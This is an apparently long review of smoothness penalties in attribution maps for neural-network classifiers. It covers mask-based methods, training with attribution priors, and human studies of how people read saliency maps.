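Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced the mask method that Scafarto and colleagues later used in their calibration experiment. It looks for the smallest region of a photograph that, when blurred, stops the network from recognising the object. In full, the objective for a mask with values m(u), from 0 (blur fully) to 1 (leave alone), is

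λ₁ Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ (|Δ₁m(u)|^β + |Δ₂m(u)|^β) + average of F.

The first term penalises the blurred area, and F is the probability of the class, averaged over random shifts of up to three pixels. In the smoothness term, Δ₁m and Δ₂m are the differences between a mask value and its neighbours in the two directions. With β = 1 this term is ordinary total variation, but the default is β = 3, which penalises steep edges more than squaring does.

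By default, λ₁ is 0.0001 and λ₂ is 0.01. The mask has only 28 by 28 cells, which the program enlarges eightfold.

The smoothness term discourages masks that fool the network without removing the object. In Fong and Vedaldi's examples, one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole it should have removed. With the default weights, a mask that sets 100 isolated cells to 0 has a penalty of 100 × 0.0001 + 400 × 0.01 = 4.01. Reducing the class probability can gain at most 1, so this mask is never worthwhile. A solid block of 10 by 10 cells has a penalty of only 0.41.

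However, the penalty alone doesn't seem to be enough. The sky example used the default weights and exponent, but replaced pixels with a constant colour instead of blurring them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many methods of this kind, credits the coarse mask and random shifts, as well as total variation, with preventing such solutions. It treats all three as optimisation tricks that make the results visually compelling, and considers the first and last terms of the objective more important.

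The penalty can also merge separate regions. Two blocks of 3 by 3 cells have a combined perimeter of 24. If they are two cells apart, filling the gap reduces the perimeter to 22. This lowers the penalty by 2 × 0.01 and adds only 6 × 0.0001 for the extra area, so the program will join the blocks even if the network doesn't use the cells between them.

Small objects are another difficulty. Because squared differences favour gradual edges, a narrow dip from 1 to 0 and back costs 2, while a wide one that falls and rises in four equal steps costs only 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi used squares when they tested whether the most important point lay on the object, in about 20,000 photographs. Their method succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for occlusion and 28 per cent for always choosing the centre. They noticed that it failed on very small objects and blamed the area and smoothness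 terms. (They had not expected it to excel at this test, because it looks for the smallest decisive part rather than the whole object.)

A later version, Extremal Perturbations, replaces the area penalty with a fixed area. According to Sarpong and Commey, this makes the result less sensitive to the choice of weights.

### Dynamask and its optional penalty

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted these ideas to recordings with several channels. Their method, Dynamask, hides a value by blending it with its neighbours in time. It minimises

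prediction error + λₐ × area term + λ_c × Σ |m(t+1) − m(t)|.

The prediction error measures how much the network's output changes when the network sees only what the mask keeps. For the area term, the user chooses a fraction of the input, such as 10 per cent. The program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list in which 10 per cent of the entries are 1 and the rest are 0. The last term is total variation along the time axis, summed over channels.

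Crabbé and van der Schaar present this last term as optional, for cases where the user expects or prefers a map without rapid changes. They set its weight, λ_c, to zero in three of their four experiments, including the one on hospital records. In another of the three, a known formula used 5 of 50 channels over an unbroken stretch of about half the recording, so the correct map was smooth. Even without the smoothness penalty, Dynamask's recall (the share of relevant points it found, averaged over thresholds) was 0.58, while the other methods scored 0.14 to 0.16 with similar precision.

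The penalty was active only in the fourth experiment, where the correct map is very fragmented. The label at each of 200 time steps depends on one of two channels. According to the published probabilities, one channel matters at about 90 per cent of the steps and the other at the rest, independently of earlier steps, so the correct map switches channels about 36 times. Each switch changes two scores by 1, for a total variation of about 72.

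Dynamask still scored well, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.56 and 0.78 for Integrated Gradients. But a mask that marked the more common channel throughout would score about 0.90 on both measures, with a total variation of zero, so these scores can't show whether the penalty made Dynamask miss the brief switches.

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how legible a mask is by its entropy, which is low when every value is close to 0 or 1, rather than by its total variation. A mask with ten values of ½ has an entropy of 6.93 and a total variation of 0. A mask with three values of 0.9 and seven of 0 has an entropy of only 0.98, but its total variation can be as high as 5.4. The second mask scores better on entropy because it clearly separates important points from unimportant ones, wherever they lie.

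### Activation Matching

Suhail and colleagues train a small network to produce a mask of zeros and ones for a photograph. Their objective has seven terms:

- Three terms compare the masked image with the original, so that the classifier has similar internal activations, similar class probabilities and the same top class.
- One term requires the top class to survive when random values replace the hidden pixels.
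- Three terms shape the mask by penalising its area, its total variation and any values between 0 and 1.

Shrinking a compact region lowers its area and its perimeter (the total variation of such a mask), so only the first four terms stop it from disappearing. In one example, about 2 per cent of the pixels in a picture of an otter, mostly on its face and fur, were enough to preserve the classification.

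The size of the region depends heavily on the penalty weights. In an image of a dog, heavy penalties leave only a tiny patch on the dog. As the weights decrease, the mask shows more of the dog and some background, and eventually the whole animal. A reader who sees only one of these masks can't tell how much of the dog the classifier normally uses.

Strong penalties could also hide a model's mistakes. In another picture, the mask included the dog's leash, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate leashes with dogs. If the dog alone is enough to preserve the prediction, a heavier penalty would favour leaving the leash out. Suhail and colleagues show only individual pictures, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

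### Penalising rough attributions during training

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, changed the network instead of the map. They trained image classifiers to minimise

prediction error + λ Σ (|φ(i+1, j) − φ(i, j)| + |φ(i, j+1) − φ(i, j)|),

where φ(i, j) is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum covers all training images. The second term is the total variation of the network's own attribution maps.

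The attributions come from "expected gradients", a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines drawn from the training data. Computing the full average at every training step would be very slow, but Erion and colleagues found that one random baseline per image was enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

A network could lower the smoothness penalty just by making all its attributions smaller. Halving every raw class score, for example, halves the attributions without changing which class ranks first. Erion and colleagues prevent this by dividing each map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty.

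They tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. From a wide range of values for λ, they chose the one that gave the lowest penalty while keeping test accuracy within 10 per cent of an ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93 to 85 per cent, so errors roughly doubled. But when they added strong random noise to the test images, the smoother network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. When they limited the loss of accuracy to 1 per cent, the gain in robustness was modest.

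Comparing two simple linear models shows why smooth attributions might help with noise. One model uses a single pixel, and the other averages a 3 by 3 block. If the whole block becomes brighter, both outputs rise by the same amount. But independent noise in each pixel disturbs the second output only a third as much, because the errors partly cancel. Penalising the total variation of plain gradients did not give the same robustness, so the choice of attribution method also matters.

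Unlike a map blurred afterwards, these maps are the network's unaltered attributions, so they can be both smooth and faithful. However, they explain the newly trained network, not the original, more accurate one, and someone who has to explain a system already in use can't replace it with a new network. Erion and colleagues call the new image models more interpretable, but they support this with example maps and didn't test it with readers.

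They also tried a related penalty on data with no natural row or grid. They used gene activity to predict how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs, and penalised the squared difference between the average attributions of genes known to interact. This improved the predictions significantly, but a penalty based on randomly rearranged links did not, so smoothness helped only when the links reflected real biology.

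### Adversarial training with blurred features

Bhusal and colleagues combine their blurring step with adversarial training rather than penalising total variation. The blurring step applies a 3 by 3 filter to features near the start of the network and adds the result to the original features. In adversarial training, the network learns from images altered to cause as many errors as possible.

The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. "Attacked" is accuracy on deliberately altered images. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps. Instability measures how much a map changes relative to the class scores, so lower is better. Faithfulness comes from a deletion test that fills removed pixels with plausible values, and higher is better.

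| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Attacked | Sparsity | Instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and blurred | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
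| CIFAR-10, adversarial and blurred | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial and blurred | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Most of the change comes from adversarial training, which greatly improves resistance to attacks but lowers ordinary accuracy by at least 10 points. Blurring then reduces instability, though only by 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks remain the most stable on this measure. Blurring also improves the faithfulness of plain gradient maps, but it slightly reduces the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST (from 0.31 to 0.28) and Imagenette (from 0.40 to 0.38).

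Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose which of three maps shown side by side was easiest to understand.

| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
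|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial and blurred | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Students clearly preferred the maps from the blurred networks, but blurring raised trust by only 0.06 points, compared with 1.06 for adversarial training. The study didn't test whether the maps helped anyone predict or correct the networks' decisions. Students also trusted the less accurate networks more, which is worrying. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network misclassified 9 per cent of unaltered images and the blurred one 19 per cent.

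### Choosing the trade-off explicitly

Tadesse and colleagues leave the network unchanged and let the user decide how much faithfulness to give up for smoothness. Their method, Property Optimized Explanations, minimises a weighted sum of losses for faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity. The smoothness loss for a map E is

Σ S(d, d′) × |E_d − E_d′|², summed over pairs of features d and d′,

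where S(d, d′) says how similar the two features are. For an image, S could be large for nearby pixels and close to zero for distant ones.

Suppose the gradient gives two similar features scores of 1 and 0. The best compromise between staying close to the gradient and reducing the squared difference between the scores, weighted by λ, leaves a gap of 1/(1 + 2λ). With λ = ½, the scores become 0.75 and 0.25. The gap shrinks as λ grows but never closes. If the penalty uses the absolute difference instead, as total variation does, the gap is 1 − λ, and the scores become equal at λ = 1. Total variation is therefore more likely to erase a distinction altogether.

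No map can fully satisfy all four properties unless the model is linear. By Tadesse and colleagues' definitions, a perfectly faithful map equals the gradient, and a perfectly robust map is the same for every input. A map can be both only if the gradient never changes, so the model must be linear. Even a linear model's map may not be smooth or sparse. The linear model with alternating weights has a rough map, and one with equal weights on every feature has a smooth map that is not sparse. Taken literally, the complexity loss (the sum of absolute scores) of a perfectly faithful map reaches zero only if the model ignores its input.

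One of their experiments compared the method with SmoothGrad on simple functions of three inputs, each between −5 and 5. For the sum of cubes, adding more noise in SmoothGrad made the maps less faithful without making them more robust. This is because the gradient for an input x is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². The added 3δ² is the same for every input, so it doesn't change the differences between maps.

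For a sum of exponentials, noise made SmoothGrad worse on both properties. The gradient is eˣ, and noise with δ = 1 multiplies its average by about 1.65, which moves the maps away from the gradient and increases the differences between them. Tadesse and colleagues' method produced the full range of optimal trade-offs on these functions, as expected, because it minimises the losses the experiment measures.

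They give less evidence about smoothness. They show maps for two ImageNet photographs and conclude that SmoothGrad improves robustness but not smoothness. Mehrpanah and colleagues' frequency measurements on a larger set of images suggest that SmoothGrad does smooth maps slightly on average.

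## Image maps tested with people

People can like an attribution map, read it with little effort, or do a task better with its help, but none of these guarantees the others. No study described here changed the smoothness of image maps alone while holding their faithfulness fixed. Most compared different attribution methods or networks, so the smoother maps also differed in other ways.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

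Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They measured how well people could predict a classifier's answers on new images, including its mistakes, reasoning that someone who understands the classifier should be able to do this. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, and 723 passed the screening.

Each participant worked with one classifier and saw one kind of map, or none. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and any maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no maps, because a map can reveal an answer without explaining it. The five studied images stayed available so that participants didn't have to memorise them.

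The study used three classifiers:

- **Wolves and huskies.** This classifier had learned from biased photographs and judged by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** This one separated two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. It seemed to rely on the leaves' edges or veins.
- **Foxes.** This was a standard ResNet50, which often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

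The classifier was wrong on half of the wolf and fox images, so a participant who always named the right animal would match the classifier's answer only half the time.

For each classifier, six groups saw maps from six attribution methods. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking parts of each picture without using the classifier. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

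| Map shown | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Input × Gradient | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

On the wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. Grad-CAM helped most, adding about four correct predictions out of 21. On the leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. No method helped on the foxes, where Grad-CAM had the lowest score.

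Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method. It was the only one that helped significantly with two of the three classifiers, but Grad-CAM had a larger average gain across all three.

### Why the best method changed

Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the features a classifier uses. The wolf classifier used the background, which covers a large area. A plain gradient map breaks such an area into many small patches, so a reader can't tell whether the classifier uses the whole area or some combination of small details. SmoothGrad reduces this problem, and Grad-CAM and occlusion largely avoid it because their maps are coarse. (The occlusion patches were a tenth of the image's width.)

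The edges and veins of leaves are thin, so the same coarseness is a disadvantage there. The plain gradient did well on the leaves, and averaging it over noisy copies of the image barely improved the result.

This explanation is plausible, but Colin and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it separately. The evidence from the leaves is also weak, because the plain gradient beat Grad-CAM by only 2.2 percentage points, or about half an image out of 21.

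For the foxes, they suggest that maps fail because highlighting a region doesn't show which of its properties the classifier uses. Knowing that the ears matter, for example, is little help without knowing which property of the ears decides the answer. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a score designed to match human judgements of similarity. Methods that highlighted more similar regions tended to be less useful, and similarity was generally highest on the foxes.

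But high similarity doesn't always make a map useless. Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 on the leaves, slightly above every method's score on the foxes, and it still helped participants significantly.

### Faithfulness and complexity as predictors

Faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would help people. Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative, relationship between a method's deletion score and its usefulness. Some of the least useful methods on the wolf and leaf images had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and μFidelity scores predicted usefulness no better.

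This doesn't show that an unfaithful map is as good as a faithful one, because the control maps, which had no connection to the classifier, never raised accuracy by more than 1.6 points. Deletion may be a poor measure of faithfulness, or all the methods may have been faithful enough for this task, so that other differences decided the result.

The study measured each map's complexity by the size of its compressed JPEG file, the closest it came to a smoothness score. JPEG stores gradual changes in fewer bytes than fine detail, so a smooth map usually makes a small file. An almost blank map also makes a small file, just as it has low total variation.

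On the wolf images, methods with simpler maps were more useful. The correlation was strong but based on only six methods, and the result on the leaf images was inconclusive. Complexity also can't explain the failure on the fox images, because the maps there were about as simple as those for the other classifiers.

### Smoothness and the detection of bias

Tadesse and colleagues cite this study as evidence that smoothness matters more than faithfulness when people try to detect a model's biases. The wolf results partly fit this reading. The two coarse methods helped people most, SmoothGrad helped almost as much, and the plain gradient helped least, even though it is the most faithful map under one of their definitions, which measures faithfulness as closeness to the plain gradient.

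Colin and colleagues did not measure smoothness, and Grad-CAM differs from the plain gradient in many other ways. SmoothGrad is a closer comparison, and it beat the plain gradient by 8.4 points, but the published tests compare each method only with no map. If SmoothGrad does not make maps smoother, as Tadesse and colleagues concluded, smoothness can't explain its advantage.

The study also included only one kind of bias, towards a large background. If a classifier relied on a thin scratch in every photograph of one class, a detailed map might reveal the bias more clearly than a coarse one. The results are consistent with smooth maps helping people notice a bias towards a large region, but they don't show that smoothness matters more than faithfulness for detecting bias in general.

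### Time and effort

Time gives a rough indication of effort. The table shows how many seconds participants in Colin and colleagues' study took on average.

| Map shown | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 208 | 213 | 202 |
| Input × Gradient | 210 | 238 | 208 |
| Integrated Gradients | 213 | 217 | 219 |
| SmoothGrad | 216 | 269 | 244 |
| Occlusion | 221 | 229 | 274 |
| Grad-CAM | 169 | 155 | 269 |

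People who saw Grad-CAM maps were the fastest on the wolves and leaves but among the slowest on the foxes. People who saw SmoothGrad maps took longer than those who saw the plain gradient on all three, so averaging away noise did not make people faster. Colin and colleagues found no link between time and usefulness. A short time is also ambiguous, because a participant may finish quickly after understanding the classifier or after giving up.

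How a map is drawn also affects how much effort it takes to read. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or hard-edged masks, with 30 people per type. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated contours as requiring more mental effort than heatmaps (5.6 against 5.0). The underlying scores came from the same set of maps, so a measure computed from those scores would miss this difference.

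### What doctors preferred

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, came closest to varying a map's appearance alone. They drew the same attribution scores in different ways, for a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina.

A heatmap usually shows only a small part of the attribution. In a heatmap for a photograph of a fireboat, the 500 highest-scored pixels stood out but held only 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. The pixels needed to reach 75 per cent included some with a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which looks black. Total variation includes the differences between such pixels, even though a viewer can't see them.

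Five ophthalmologists took part in two comparisons, and two of them judged each image. They first diagnosed the photograph, then saw two versions of the map side by side and chose the one that better supported their evaluation.

The first comparison used 87 images. One version of the map showed the scores unchanged. The other capped the highest 5 per cent of scores, which makes fainter regions easier to see, and set the lowest 30 per cent to zero. The doctors preferred the unchanged version by about two to one. They said the capped version highlighted more irrelevant features, while the unchanged one missed more of the important ones.

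The second comparison used 51 images and compared the capped version with a cleaner one. To make the cleaner version, a program filled small holes in the highlighted regions, removed small stray spots, and drew only the outlines of the most important remaining regions. The doctors preferred the outlines, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed important features more often. Missed features were a reason in 31 of the 36 cases where a doctor did not prefer the outlines.

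In both comparisons, the doctors usually chose the version that left out more of what they considered important. This is a risk in medicine because early signs of the disease include tiny damaged blood vessels, which look like small spots. A program that removes stray spots to make a map clearer may remove these too.

The second comparison also changed more than fragmentation, because outlines leave most of the photograph uncovered, and the doctors may have valued that. Sundararajan and colleagues did not measure whether either version improved diagnoses, though they say accuracy would be the proper test. They also warn that cleaning a map can misrepresent a network that relies on noise-like textures.

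### Preferences for maps from retrained networks

The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study also preferred cleaner maps, but those maps came from different networks. Each student rated 60 maps without knowing which network had produced each one. Their comments suggest that many judged a map by how well it fitted the object. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and said that one from the blurred network "better matches the object". Judged this way, a map from a network that uses the background would score poorly even if it were correct.

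In an earlier study, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks with a penalty on the squared gradient of the prediction error. The penalty makes gradients smaller everywhere, but it doesn't compare neighbouring pixels. They thought the resulting gradient maps looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, but said they could not support this with numbers, so the study isn't evidence that smoother maps are easier to interpret.

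Eleven people took part, but none of them judged a gradient map. They saw images of digits that an attack had altered until a network misread them, and for each image they named the two digits they found most plausible. The table shows how often they chose the network's wrong answer as the most plausible, and how often the network's mistake counted as reasonable. A mistake was reasonable if the person found the wrong answer plausible or could not recognise the image as any digit.

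| Network | Handwritten digits: fooled | Reasonable | House numbers: fooled | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| With gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

Fooling the penalised network required changes that made more sense to people, which suggests that the network's gradients follow the shapes of digits more closely. But the differences in unreasonable mistakes fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08), and the result does not show whether people can read the maps more easily.

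Ross and Doshi-Velez also warn that smoothing an ordinary network's maps can hide background pixels that an attacker could exploit.

### Automatic comparisons with people

Some scores measure how closely a map matches an object's outline or the places where people look. These scores are easy to automate, but smooth maps can score higher for reasons unrelated to the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well one such score matches human judgement. The score, computed automatically, was the area where the highlighted region and the object in the photograph overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. Each participant completed 60 trials. In each, they saw nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings, and marked those that captured the object.

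More overlap led people to accept more versions, but the effect depended on how the map was drawn. An increase of 0.1 in overlap added about 0.8 accepted versions for heatmaps and 0.9 for contours, but only 0.4 for masks. People accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended well beyond the object, and 2.4 when it covered only part of it, though both errors can produce the same overlap score. Blurring spreads a map's highlights, so it may make people more likely to accept a map by making it cover too much instead of too little.

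The way a map is displayed can break it into pieces. A map of a polar bear had two bright regions joined by a darker one at the waist. A participant who saw it as a heatmap accepted six of the nine versions. Another saw it as a mask, which split the bear in two, and accepted three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the split led the second participant to accept fewer, though the two participants may also have had different standards.

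They also found that people accepted fewer versions of maps with high entropy, which here means that the scores take many different values. Rearranging the pixels leaves the entropy unchanged, so this finding is not evidence about smoothness. All the maps came from Grad-CAM, so the study included no finely scattered ones.

Blurring alone can improve a score based on human gaze. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares heatmaps of where people looked with attention maps from models that process images and text. Attention maps show how strongly a model weights each part of its input, which is not the same as attribution. The researchers blurred every model's maps by up to 64 pixels on a map 256 pixels wide. They chose the best amount of blur on 160 images, tested it on 40 others, and repeated this until they had tested every image.

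Blurring the maps raised every model's similarity to the human heatmaps by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points, where 100% is the highest score the human data allowed, but did not change the models' ranking. Participants had looked at the photographs, not the maps, so the gain does not show that blurred maps are easier to read or more useful.

### Clean maps from random networks

A map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random values and computes the map again. If the map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. One version of the test randomises the layers cumulatively until none of the original weights remain, and another randomises only one layer.

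For example, if a linear model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. A method that only traced the outlines in a photograph would give the same map whatever the weights were.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed a comparison of maps from trained and random networks. The others gave very similar maps for both. A companion test trains a network on randomly assigned labels, so it can only guess on new images, but many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, among the methods that failed.

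Those results show why relying on ratings is risky. Someone who sees only the map of the zero can't tell that the network was guessing, and might well rate the map highly. The results bear less directly on total variation, because a clean-looking map is not always smooth. For example, Guided Backpropagation's maps look crisp but contain more fine detail than the plain gradient's.

Later work has questioned what the test measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated it with eight methods. All those that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to random weights. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that random weights make the network's function less smooth and so add noise to its gradients. A map could then change partly because it has become noisier. The effect also depends on how the experimenter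 draws the random weights.

A method may also appear to fail because of how the researcher drew its maps. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that maps from two very different networks can look alike if a program shows only the size of each score, not its sign. For example, the scores 3 and −2 look the same as −3 and 2, although the two networks respond to both pixels in opposite ways.

Using the test to rank methods is also problematic. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* shows that uninformative maps can score very well on it if their pixels vary independently. For example, a program that drew new random scores each time, without using the network, would score well because its two maps would be unrelated. A cleaner map that contains some information may therefore fail a test that a fragmented, uninformative map can pass.
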